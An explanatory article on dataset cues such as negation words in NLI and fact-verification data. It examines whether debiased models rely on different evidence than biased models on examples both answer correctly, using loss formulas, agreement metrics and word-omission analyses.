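# Do debiased models use the same evidence as biased models on examples both get right?

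## Biased models, debiased models and the examples both get right

Machine-learning models often learn regularities in their training data that have little to do with the task. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) cites a case from image recognition, in which a network may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human because guitars in its training pictures appear with people and not with monkeys. Researchers call such a regularity a dataset bias. The guitar is a cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A debiased model is one that has been trained or altered to rely less on the cue, a process called debiasing.

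Models learn cues because cues are usually right. On a large share of examples, a model that relies on the cue therefore gives the same correct label as a model that does the task as intended. The two models may still use different evidence, meaning the parts or features of the input on which an answer depends. Researchers judge a debiasing method mostly by examples on which the cue misleads. Answers alone can't show whether the method also changes the evidence a model uses on the many examples where the cue is right.

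### A sentence pair with two routes to the label

Most of the experiments concern natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes the hypothesis false, and neutral otherwise.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) includes a typical pair. The premise is "What's truly striking, though, is that Jobs has never really let this idea go." The hypothesis is "Jobs never held onto an idea for long." The label is contradiction, because a man who has never let an idea go has held onto at least one. But the hypothesis also contains the word "never", and in NLI training data negation in the hypothesis goes with contradiction so often that a classifier could guess the label without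 the premise. A model can therefore get this pair right either by comparing the two sentences or by relying on "never". If the premise instead described a man who dropped every project within a week, the right label would be entailment, but "never" would still suggest contradiction.

The cue comes from the way people wrote the data. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed photo captions to about 2,500 crowd workers. For each caption a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This gave 570,152 sentence pairs. Negating something is a quick way to write a false caption, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*,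 found the trace of it. They scored each word by its pointwise mutual information with each label,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would produce. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" came out as strong signs of contradiction. Vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" went with entailment, and both words appear in the sample answer that the workers had in front of them.

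No single word occurs often enough to predict the labels across the whole dataset, but together the cues predict many of them. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most frequent label.

In the training set of 206,175 NLI examples used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 (0.7 percent) are entailments with a negation word. A model that always predicts contradiction when "never" appears therefore has few training examples to correct it.

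### The datasets, and the tests on which the cue fails

MultiNLI, or MNLI, the source of the pair about Jobs, is a successor to SNLI that covers a wider range of text. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected its 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five genres have training data, so results are reported on two test sets. The matched set draws on the same sources as the training data, and the mismatched set draws on the others (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017). The simple hypothesis-only classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained reached 54 percent on the matched set and 52 percent on the mismatched set.

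FEVER is a dataset for fact verification. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, describe its 185,445 claims, which annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A model receives a claim with a passage from Wikipedia and must decide whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information. (FEVER's own word for the passage is "evidence". "Passage" is the safer word here, since a model's evidence is whatever its answer depends on, in the claim or outside it.)

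Negation is a cue in FEVER too. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83 percent of the training claims containing "did not" carry the label "refutes". Most of these experiments use BERT, a language model that is small by present standards. When Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained it on claims without passages, it reached 61.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same label.

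Here, an out-of-distribution test is a test set on which the cue no longer predicts the label. Schuster and colleagues built one, FEVER-Symmetric, by hand. They took a pair such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with a passage that calls him English, and wrote a second pair in which the claim and passage both call him American. The passage supports the claim in each pair. Swapping the passages gives two more pairs, in which the passage refutes the claim. Every claim appears once with each label, so its wording does not help predict the label. They turned 239 original pairs into 956 this way. An ordinary BERT scored 86.2 percent on the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development set but only 58.3 percent on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50.

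The usual out-of-distribution test for NLI is HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, which tests whether models rely on word overlap. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." A model can predict this label from who paid whom, or from the shortcut that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words. Swapping the judge and the actor in the premise keeps the same words but removes the entailment. HANS has 10,000 template sentences for each of three versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis reuses words of the premise in any order, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit of it. The shortcut gives the right answer in half the examples. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older models on MNLI, then tested them on HANS. All four were nearly always right where the shortcut works,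 but mostly scored below 10 percent where it fails. BERT scored 0 percent when the subject and object were swapped.

Results like these show that many of the correct answers on the favourable half depended little on grammar. However, they come from changing the examples, so they are not direct evidence about any individual correct answer on MNLI itself.

### Biased, ordinary and debiased models

Researchers build a biased model, designed to rely on a particular cue, to find out which training examples can be solved using that cue. The most common design withholds part of the input, such as the premise in a hypothesis-only model for NLI or the passage in a claim-only model for FEVER.

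Another design gives a model the whole input but very little capacity. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, because they expected it to learn the simple regularities and little else. On FEVER, their TinyBERT scored 69.4 percent on the development set and 43.1 percent on FEVER-Symmetric; the full BERT scored 85.6 and 55.1. Utama and colleagues kept the full-size network but limited its training data. They added a number that usually coded the label to some MNLI hypotheses, then trained BERT for three passes over only 2,000 examples. It was then right on 98 percent of test examples where the number matched the label and 8 percent where it did not. Researchers who know the cue precisely can also supply it as features. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases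 in Corpora*, gave a small classifier the overlap measures that HANS is built around.

The design of the biased model affects any comparison of evidence. A hypothesis-only model cannot use the premise, so it already differs from a full model that does, and the open question is how each treats the words of the hypothesis. TinyBERT receives both sentences, so its correct answers may rest partly on the premise, and nobody knows in advance which words they depend on.

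A complete study needs an ordinary model and a debiased model as well as the biased one. The ordinary model is a full model trained in the standard way, without debiasing. The debiased model is the same size and usually has the same architecture, but its training objective discourages use of the cue. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained all three on SNLI. Many other studies compare only a biased model with an ordinary one. Their results may not hold for a debiased model, which has to be examined separately. For example, if an ordinary BERT uses the premise in the pair about Jobs, debiasing may have had nothing to repair there, but if it uses "never", debiasing may or may not have changed that.

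A shared correct example is one that both of the models being compared answer correctly. This depends on which two models are compared, so an example that TinyBERT and a debiased BERT share may be one that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The "easy" examples often mentioned in the literature are not necessarily shared correct examples. Gururangan and colleagues call an example easy when their hypothesis-only classifier gets it right, even if the full model gets it wrong. The strongest of the three full models they tested on SNLI got few easy examples wrong. It was right on 93.4 percent of them and 72.7 percent of the rest.

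### How debiasing changes the loss

The main debiasing methods all use the biased model's predictions to adjust the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The main model is the full model being trained, which will become the debiased model. Here, b(k) and m(k) are the probabilities that the biased model and the main model give to label k, and y is the true label. Standard training uses the same loss, the cross-entropy −ln m(y), for every example.

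*Example reweighting* multiplies this loss by a weight that falls as the biased model becomes more confident of the true label:

loss = −(1 − b(y)) · ln m(y).

An early version by Schuster and colleagues used no biased model. They computed weights from the phrases in each FEVER claim, giving more weight to claims where a give-away phrase appears with an unexpected label. BERT gained 3.3 points on FEVER-Symmetric and lost 1.6 on the ordinary development pairs.

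*Debiased focal loss*, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, raises the weight to a power γ:

loss = −(1 − b(y))^γ · ln m(y).

Setting γ to 0 gives standard training, and setting it to 1 gives reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2 by default.

*Product of experts* combines the two models before computing the loss. It multiplies their probabilities label by label and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

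c(k) = b(k) · m(k) / Σ_j b(j) · m(j), with loss = −ln c(y).

Training updates the main model to make the two models' combined prediction correct, and the biased model is discarded afterwards. The biased model is meant to account for what the cue explains, leaving the main model to learn the rest.

The methods' names are not always reliable. Mathew's "product of experts" reweights examples instead of multiplying the two models' probabilities. Each example's weight is 1/(q^λ + ε), where q is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, λ is 1.5 and ε is presumably a small constant. This is an odd form of reweighting, because an example loses weight whenever the biased model is confident, even if it is wrong. Mathew puts the weight at about 0.3 for a hypothesis like "Nobody is sleeping" and about 2.8 for one without a strong cue. These weights are better read as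 an illustration than as measurements, because they differ by a factor of more than nine, while the formula allows at most 5.2 (with three labels, q cannot fall below one third).

### One example worked through

Suppose the true label of the pair about Jobs is contradiction. With the true label listed first, suppose also that the biased model gives the three labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and that the main model, partway through training, gives them (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Under standard training, the main model's loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51.

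Under product of experts, the three products are 0.54, 0.01 and 0.01. They sum to 0.56, so the combined probability of contradiction is 0.54/0.56 = 0.964, and the loss is −ln 0.964 = 0.04.

The size of the learning step depends on the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes with the main model's scores. For the true label's score (its logit, which the network turns into a probability), the gradient is the label's probability in the loss minus one. In standard training that is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. With product of experts it is 0.964 − 1, or about −0.04, so the example pushes the main model towards "contradiction" less than a tenth as strongly.

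In the next table, the main model stays at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the biased model varies. Each entry is the size of the gradient on the true label's score.

| Training objective | Biased model gives the true label 0.9 | Biased model gives each label 1/3 | Biased model gives the true label 0.05 and a wrong label 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reweighting | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
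| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Product of experts | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

When the biased model is confidently right, all three methods shrink the example's training step to almost nothing. When it has no preference, product of experts leaves the step unchanged, while the weighting methods still shrink it. When it is confidently wrong, product of experts more than doubles the step.

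### What the methods achieve, and what they leave unsaid

Debiased models do better on out-of-distribution tests, but the size of the gain depends on who runs the code. In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) retrained several methods with BERT and averaged six runs of each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI, matched | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
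| Ordinary BERT | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 83.9 | 66.1 | 80.5 | 65.1 |
| Product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 84.1 | 63.6 | 84.4 | 64.3 |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported a gain of 4.4 points on HANS for product of experts. In the replication, the gain was 0.8 points, well within the spread between runs. The gains on FEVER-Symmetric replicated better. Evidently, a model can still behave much like an ordinary one after debiasing, so calling it "debiased" describes how it was trained and doesn't guarantee that its behavior changed.

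Even a solid gain does not show whether a debiased model uses different evidence. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, point out that such tests concern a model's predictions and do not reveal what caused the improvement. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared their models with the biased model example by example and found that the losses of the two correlate less after debiasing. But a loss is computed from the probability of the true label, so the correlation does not show whether two models use the same words.

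The loss functions are computed from label probabilities, and no term refers to evidence such as the word "never" or the premise. With reweighting and focal loss, the update to the main model for any single example has the same direction as in standard training but is smaller. If a standard step on the pair about Jobs would strengthen the link from "never" to contradiction, the debiased step would strengthen it too, but by less.

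Any change in the evidence used on shared correct examples must therefore come from training on other examples, which update the same parameters. An entailment with "never" in its hypothesis keeps most of its weight or gains some, and learning from it could weaken "never" as a sign of contradiction everywhere, including in the pair about Jobs. The model could also learn to treat such examples as exceptions and keep using the shortcut on the rest. McCoy and colleagues describe how this might happen with word overlap. Of the 261 MNLI training examples that contradict the overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can fit those 133 by learning another shortcut, based on negation, and still rely on overlap for other examples.

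Down-weighting also has a drawback. Gururangan and colleagues note that easy examples contain real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal", and that a cue does not make any individual example wrong. Utama and colleagues warn that down-weighting such examples may lose useful training signal. To counter this, they gradually flatten the biased model's probabilities during training, so that the down-weighted examples regain some of their influence. They acknowledge that the model may then start relying on the cue again.

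Giving up this signal makes sense only if we assume that the main model would otherwise use the cue wherever it is available, as the biased model does. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues make this assumption when they write that, in product of experts, the gradient shrinks only if both models are capturing biases. In fact, the gradient shrinks whenever the combined probability of the true label is high. A main model that reached its 0.6 by comparing the two sentences about Jobs loses exactly as much signal as one that reached it through "never". Accuracy cannot test the assumption because it doesn't show which evidence a model used. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested it for ordinary models on MNLI and FEVER in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* and found that it does not hold in general.

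## Counting shared answers on SNLI

An easy way to check a debiased model is to count how often it gives the same label as the biased model. Mathew did this on SNLI in April 2026, using three versions of ELECTRA-small, a pretrained language model with 14 million parameters. The hypothesis-only version labelled 45.80 percent of the 9,824 test examples correctly. On the same test set, the ordinary version was right on 89.30 percent of examples and agreed with the hypothesis-only version on 49.85 percent. The version debiased by reweighting was right on 89.10 percent and agreed with the hypothesis-only version on 45.00 percent.

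Mathew takes the 4.85-point drop to confirm that the debiased model relies less on the hypothesis alone and more on how the two sentences relate. But most of the agreement comes from correct answers, which are weak evidence that a model relies on the cue.

### What the agreement consists of

Two models agree when both are right or when both choose the same wrong label. The ordinary model is wrong on 10.70 percent of the test set, so shared wrong answers can make up at most 10.70 of the 49.85 points of agreement. At least 39.15 points must be shared correct answers.

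The accuracies allow a tighter bound. Let C be the percentage of examples that both models get right. The ordinary model alone is right on 89.30 − C percent and the hypothesis-only model alone on 45.80 − C percent, so both are wrong on the remaining C − 35.10 percent. Agreement is highest if they always choose the same wrong label on those examples, which gives 2C − 35.10 percent. C must therefore be at least 42.48 for agreement to reach 49.85 percent, so shared correct answers make up at least 85 percent of the agreement. For the debiased model, the same calculation gives at least 89 percent.

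Two models always agree on the label of an example they both get right. Mathew's ordinary and debiased models both correctly label the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping" a contradiction, and the hypothesis-only model very probably does too. This example therefore adds equally to both agreement scores, whatever evidence the debiased model used.

### How much agreement chance would produce

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose that the models are right on independent sets of examples and that their wrong answers fall evenly on the two wrong labels. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

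p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / 2.

Chance agreement between the ordinary and hypothesis-only models is 0.893 × 0.458 + 0.107 × 0.542 / 2, or 43.8 percent. It is also 43.8 percent for the debiased model, which is slightly less accurate. Actual agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 percent for the ordinary model to 45.00 percent for the debiased one, or from 6.1 points above chance to 1.2. By this estimate, debiasing removed about four fifths of the excess agreement, a larger effect than the raw percentages suggest.

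However, the result depends on how often independent models are assumed to choose the same wrong label. Chance agreement would be 40.9 percent if they never did and 46.7 percent if they always did. The ordinary model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model is above this range. The debiased model's agreement is within it, so it could be slightly above or below chance.

### Where the missing agreement could have gone

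Agreement can fall because the debiased model gives different wrong answers or because it makes new errors on examples that the hypothesis-only model gets right. The table shows two invented breakdowns for the debiased model, both consistent with all of Mathew's accuracy and agreement figures.

| Percent of the test set | Ordinary model | Debiased model, if it mainly loses correct answers | Debiased model, if it mainly changes its wrong answers |
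|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44.50 | 40.50 | 43.50 |
| Both wrong, same label | 5.35 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 4.05 | 1.10 | 7.10 |
| Only the full model right | 44.80 | 48.60 | 45.60 |
| Only the hypothesis-only model right | 1.30 | 5.30 | 2.30 |
| Label agreement | 49.85 | 45.00 | 45.00 |

In the middle column, the debiased model fails on about 390 more of the examples that the hypothesis-only model gets right, but it makes up for nearly all of them on the examples that model gets wrong. In the last column, it is right about as often as before on both kinds of example, and most of the change is in which wrong label it picks. The table would be the same whichever words the debiased model used on the 40.50 or 43.50 percent of examples that both models get right.

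Debiased models do make new errors on easy examples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied debiased focal loss to InferSent, an older recurrent network, and tested it on SNLI. Accuracy on the hard examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, rose from 68.91 to 73.05 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 84.24 to 73.54 percent. If about 67 percent of the test set is easy, as Gururangan and colleagues' classifier implies, accuracy on the easy examples must have fallen from about 92 to 74 percent. That drop alone would remove 12 percent of the test set from the shared correct answers. With BERT, the drop on easy examples was much smaller, from about 95 to 93 percent. In both cases, some of the fall in the agreement score would come from getting easy examples wrong, even though the fall would look like progress.

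### How far to trust the figures

Mathew's single-author paper has inconsistencies that affect its main result. The most serious is in the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, which is 45.80 percent in the results table but 57.7 percent in the introduction and conclusion. If both models were evaluated on the same test set, the higher figure is incompatible with the 45.00 percent agreement reported after debiasing, because models that are right on 89.10 and 57.7 percent of the examples must both be right on at least 46.8 percent. The two hypothesis-only accuracies may come from different models or different data, but the paper does not say so.

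Mathew also attributes the 57.7 percent to *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), but that paper reported 69.00 percent on the SNLI test set, using an InferSent model trained on hypotheses alone. Even a small classifier in *HypoNLI* (2020) reached 60.2 percent using only single give-away words as features. A pretrained model at 45.80 percent has evidently failed to learn much of the cue. It trained for 0.2 hours, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model, so it may have needed longer.

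This weakens the test, because a debiased model could still use cues that the biased model never learned. A more accurate biased model would also share more correct answers with the full models. If it matched Poliak and colleagues' 69 percent accuracy, it and Mathew's ordinary model would both be right on at least 58.3 percent of the test set.

According to the abstract, the best debiasing strength came from an ablation, an experiment that varies one setting at a time, but the figure caption describes this ablation as "simulated". The abstract also reports a 4.71-point fall in agreement, while the results table gives 4.85.

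The claim that dataset cues cause 38.6 percent of the ordinary model's errors comes with no definition of such an error. The natural reading is that the hypothesis-only model makes the same mistake. Shared wrong answers would then make up 4.13 percent of the test set and shared correct answers 45.72 percent, so the ordinary model would have to be right on 99.8 percent of the examples that the hypothesis-only model gets right. This is hard to believe, because the best full model in Gururangan and colleagues' study scored 93.4 percent on the study's easy examples.

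With no repeated runs either, the 4.85 points are best treated as a preliminary result.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from c_obs, the share of examples on which both are right or both are wrong, and corrects it for the overlap expected from independent errors:

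c_exp = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means the two models' results overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means both models are right and wrong on exactly the same examples. Two wrong answers count as overlap even if the models predict different labels.

Mathew does not report c_obs, but the invented breakdowns show what it would add. The ordinary model's κ with the hypothesis-only model is 0.14. After debiasing, κ is −0.01 if the model mainly loses correct answers and 0.10 if it mainly changes its wrong ones. Label agreement is 45.00 percent in both cases, so reporting κ as well would have told them apart. (These values need to be read against their ceiling. With accuracies as far apart as 89.30 and 45.80 percent, κ cannot exceed 0.18.)

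A low κ does not by itself mean that debiasing succeeded. The figures for InferSent imply that its κ with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from about 0.26 to 0.01 after debiasing, which is close to independence. The debiased network was about equally accurate on easy and hard examples, mostly because it had become much worse on the easy ones.

Error consistency can reveal a change in evidence when the errors change too. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, which people mostly classify by shape. A network that classified by shape 20.5 percent of the time had an error consistency (κ) of 0.066 with people. Another, trained to rely on shape, did so 81.4 percent of the time and had a κ of 0.195. The comparison works because shape and texture correspond to different answers in these images. In an ordinary picture of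 a cat, both correspond to "cat", so a network that relies on either one can be right.

Geirhos and colleagues write that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. They also note that trials on which accurate systems agree reveal little about strategy, and that the few errors are the most informative. On the shared correct examples alone, c_obs and c_exp are both 1, so κ is 0/0, which is undefined.

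κ also becomes unstable as accuracy approaches 100 percent. If two models each make 20 errors on 1,000 examples, a single additional shared error raises κ by 0.05.

### Probabilistic agreement

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to use the models' probabilities. They wanted to compare language models that grade or train one another. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula as κ but redefines both terms. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same label if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

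c_obs = average over examples of Σ_k p₁(k) · p₂(k).

For classification with K labels, expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (K − 1),

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the true label.

CAPA counts different wrong labels as disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Error consistency is 1 because both models get the first question right and the second wrong, but CAPA is only 0.21.

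If only the chosen labels are known, CAPA assigns each choice a probability of 1. Expected agreement on SNLI is then the 43.8 percent calculated above, and Mathew's figures give a CAPA of 0.11 before debiasing and 0.02 after. These values are the same for both invented breakdowns, so CAPA corrects label agreement for chance but doesn't show whether the debiased model lost correct answers. Agreement above chance also doesn't have to come from a particular cue. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes across 130 language models, but they could not fully explain why.

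They use shared mistakes as a proxy for shared internal mechanisms, partly because outputs are available even when a model's weights are private. Shared correct examples contain no mistakes, but CAPA, unlike error consistency, can still be calculated on them, because the probabilities vary. To see what it then measures, suppose that each model divides its remaining probability evenly between the two wrong labels. The numerator of CAPA becomes

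c_obs − c_exp = 1.5 · Cov(p₁(y), p₂(y)),

where y is the true label and Cov is the covariance across examples. CAPA is therefore positive when the two models tend to be confident on the same examples. A hypothesis-only model might be confident about the pair about Jobs because of "never", and a debiased model because the two sentences plainly conflict. Their confidence would match, but their evidence would not.

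CAPA can also be 0 for two models that use identical evidence. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the true label of every example and 0.2 to each wrong label, the covariance is zero, so the model's CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0.

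## Which words two models rely on in MNLI and FEVER

In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar deleted one word at a time from examples that an ordinary BERT and a biased model both classified correctly, and compared the effects on the two models to see which words each depended on.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar used two biased models. One was a BERT of the same size that saw only the hypothesis in MNLI or the claim in FEVER. The other was TinyBERT, which saw the whole input. Using each biased model on both datasets gave four comparisons, all on validation data, with 9,815 pairs from MNLI's matched set and 19,997 from FEVER. The examples they call easy are shared correct examples.

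### The omission score

BERT reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The omission score of a token t is the amount by which the true label's logit falls when t is missing from the input:

e(t) = f(x)_y − f(x without t)_y,

where x is the input, y is its true label and f(x)_y is the logit that model f gives to y. A positive score means that the token supported the right answer, and a negative score means that it counted against it.

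The scores for all the tokens in an example form a vector. Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared the biased model's vector b with the main model's vector m by their cosine similarity:

cos(b, m) = Σ_t b(t) · m(t) / ( √Σ_t b(t)² · √Σ_t m(t)² ).

This is 1 when the two sets of scores are proportional, and 0 when, for example, the two models depend on entirely different tokens.

In an invented example, the premise is "Tom left home at dawn", the hypothesis is "Tom never left home" and the label is contradiction. Suppose the hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a logit of 3.2, which falls to 0.4 without "never". The omission score of "never" is then 2.8. The table compares the scores of all four hypothesis tokens in this model and two possible full models.

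| Token removed | Hypothesis-only model | Full model A | Full model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| never | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| left | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| home | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

For model A, the products of the paired scores sum to 4.79 and the vectors have lengths 2.82 and 2.38, so the similarity is 4.79 / (2.82 × 2.38) = 0.71. Model B, like the hypothesis-only model, depends almost entirely on "never", and its similarity is 0.998.

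Model B's score for "never" is half the hypothesis-only model's, but cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores. This makes sense for comparing models whose logits are on different scales, though it would also hide some effects of debiasing. If a debiasing method halved the influence of every token, the model's similarity to the biased model would not change.

### From a similarity score to a verdict

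Judging whether a similarity of 0.71 means that two models rely on different evidence requires a cut-off. To find one, Amirkhani and Pilehvar themselves labelled 1,000 examples that both models got right, 250 for each comparison. They divided the similarity scale into 20 bins of equal width and sampled evenly across them, so that the sample included plenty of very similar and very dissimilar pairs of vectors. For each example, they looked at both models' omission scores and judged whether the dominant tokens differed significantly.

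Both annotators labelled 40 of the examples, apparently 40 in each comparison. They agreed on 90% of these for the partial-input models and 87.5% for TinyBERT, which would be 36 and 35 out of 40. These figures are not corrected for chance, and two people who each called half the examples similar at random would agree about 50% of the time.

Cosine similarity matched their judgements closely, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranging from 0.925 to 0.974. AUC is the probability that an example judged similar has a higher cosine than one judged different, and 0.5 would be chance.

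For each comparison, Amirkhani and Pilehvar then chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the hand-labelled examples. They counted every example that both models got right as handled differently if it fell below this threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of examples below the threshold that the annotators had judged different) and recall (the share of examples judged different that fall below the threshold).

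| Biased model compared with ordinary BERT | Shared correct examples (share of validation set) | AUC | F1, percent | Handled differently (share of shared correct examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, hypothesis-only BERT | 5,381 (54.8%) | 0.974 | 93.4 | 1,723 (32.0%) |
| MNLI, TinyBERT | 6,090 (62.0%) | 0.965 | 94.0 | 1,973 (32.4%) |
| FEVER, claim-only BERT | 12,627 (63.1%) | 0.969 | 94.5 | 3,794 (30.0%) |
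| FEVER, TinyBERT | 13,328 (66.6%) | 0.925 | 90.9 | 6,599 (49.5%) |

Of the examples both models got right, the ordinary BERT handled about a third differently from the biased model in three of the comparisons, and close to half for FEVER with TinyBERT. If the omission scores are a fair guide to what the models use, the assumption that a full model relies on the cue wherever the biased model succeeds is wrong for a large minority of examples.

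The percentages are less certain than the F1 scores suggest. Amirkhani and Pilehvar computed F1 on the same 250 examples that they used to choose the threshold. They also sampled evenly from 20 similarity bins, which gives extra weight to very high and very low similarities wherever these are rare in the full data, and such cases are the easiest to judge. If many examples in the full data lie close to the threshold, the classifier will make more mistakes there than it did on the sample. A safer estimate would weight the share that the annotators judged different in each bin by the number of examples in that bin, which requires no new labels and no threshold.

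The figure for FEVER with TinyBERT is the least reliable, since both AUC and F1 are lowest there. It also isn't fully comparable with the claim-only figure, because the TinyBERT comparison includes the words of the passage. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest that this mismatch explains why debiasing with TinyBERT had worked less well on FEVER than debiasing with a partial-input model. Modarressi and colleagues later found some support for this. With similar loss functions, accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric was 65.2 percent with a claim-only biased model and 62.6 percent with TinyBERT, but each figure had a standard deviation of more than two points across runs.

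### Contradictions and entailments

In one MNLI example from Amirkhani and Pilehvar, the biased model predicts contradiction mostly because the hypothesis contains "never". The ordinary BERT also relies on "worked" in the premise and on the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. In a FEVER example, the biased model relies on "only", while the ordinary BERT also relies on the conflict between "film" in the passage and "podcast" in the claim.

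In both cases the full model relies on more words than the biased model, but it may still use the cue. In the first example, the phrase it depends on includes "never". "Handled differently" therefore covers models that use other evidence along with the cue, as well as models that don't use the cue at all.

In both FEVER comparisons, and in MNLI with the hypothesis-only model, supported or entailed examples made up a large share of the examples the two models handled differently, and refuted or contradicted examples made up the smallest share. Refuted claims had the smallest share in FEVER even though they are the most common label in its validation set, at 43.4 percent, ahead of supported claims at 39.9 percent.

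Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that on contradictions the full model relies heavily on the same cues as the biased model. They suggest debiasing methods take the label into account, for example by down-weighting supported claims less.

The pattern has other possible explanations, though. On entailments, a full model could be using the word-overlap shortcut, which a hypothesis-only model cannot use. An ordinary BERT that relied on overlap would score the hypothesis words differently than the hypothesis-only model does, and the example would count as handled differently even though both models used a shortcut.

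Contradictions are a problem because a negation word is often both a cue and the reason for the label. Without "never", the hypothesis in the invented example becomes "Tom left home", which the premise entails. A model that compares the two sentences correctly should therefore lose most of its support for contradiction without "never". It should lose much less without "Tom", because "never left home" still conflicts with the premise. Its scores would look much like model B's, and its similarity to the hypothesis-only model would be close to 1. The same goes for "never" in the pair about Jobs.

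Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *DBR*, where they used attributions to find cue words for a debiasing method. They note that a high-scoring word may really matter, such as "excellent" in a film review, and that masking it can destroy the sentence's meaning.

A similar pattern of scores means that the same words mattered to both models, possibly for different reasons. So the ordinary BERT did not necessarily use a shortcut on the two thirds of shared correct examples above the threshold.

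### What the annotators could not check

The annotators judged the same omission scores that were used to compute the cosine similarity. Their agreement with the cosine similarity shows that it summarizes two sets of scores well, but not that the scores capture which words the models rely on. If the scores are misleading, the annotators' judgments and the cosine similarity will both be wrong.

Redundant words can cause this. Suppose a hypothesis contains both "never" and "nothing", and a model predicts contradiction whenever it sees at least one negation word. Deleting either word changes little because the other is still there, so both score near zero even though the model's answer depends entirely on negation. Deleting both together would reveal this dependence, but omission scores measure the effect of deleting only one token at a time.

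Deleting a word can also produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data, such as "Tom never home." The change in the logit may then partly reflect the broken grammar. Two models of different sizes may respond differently to that grammar even if they treat the intact sentence alike.

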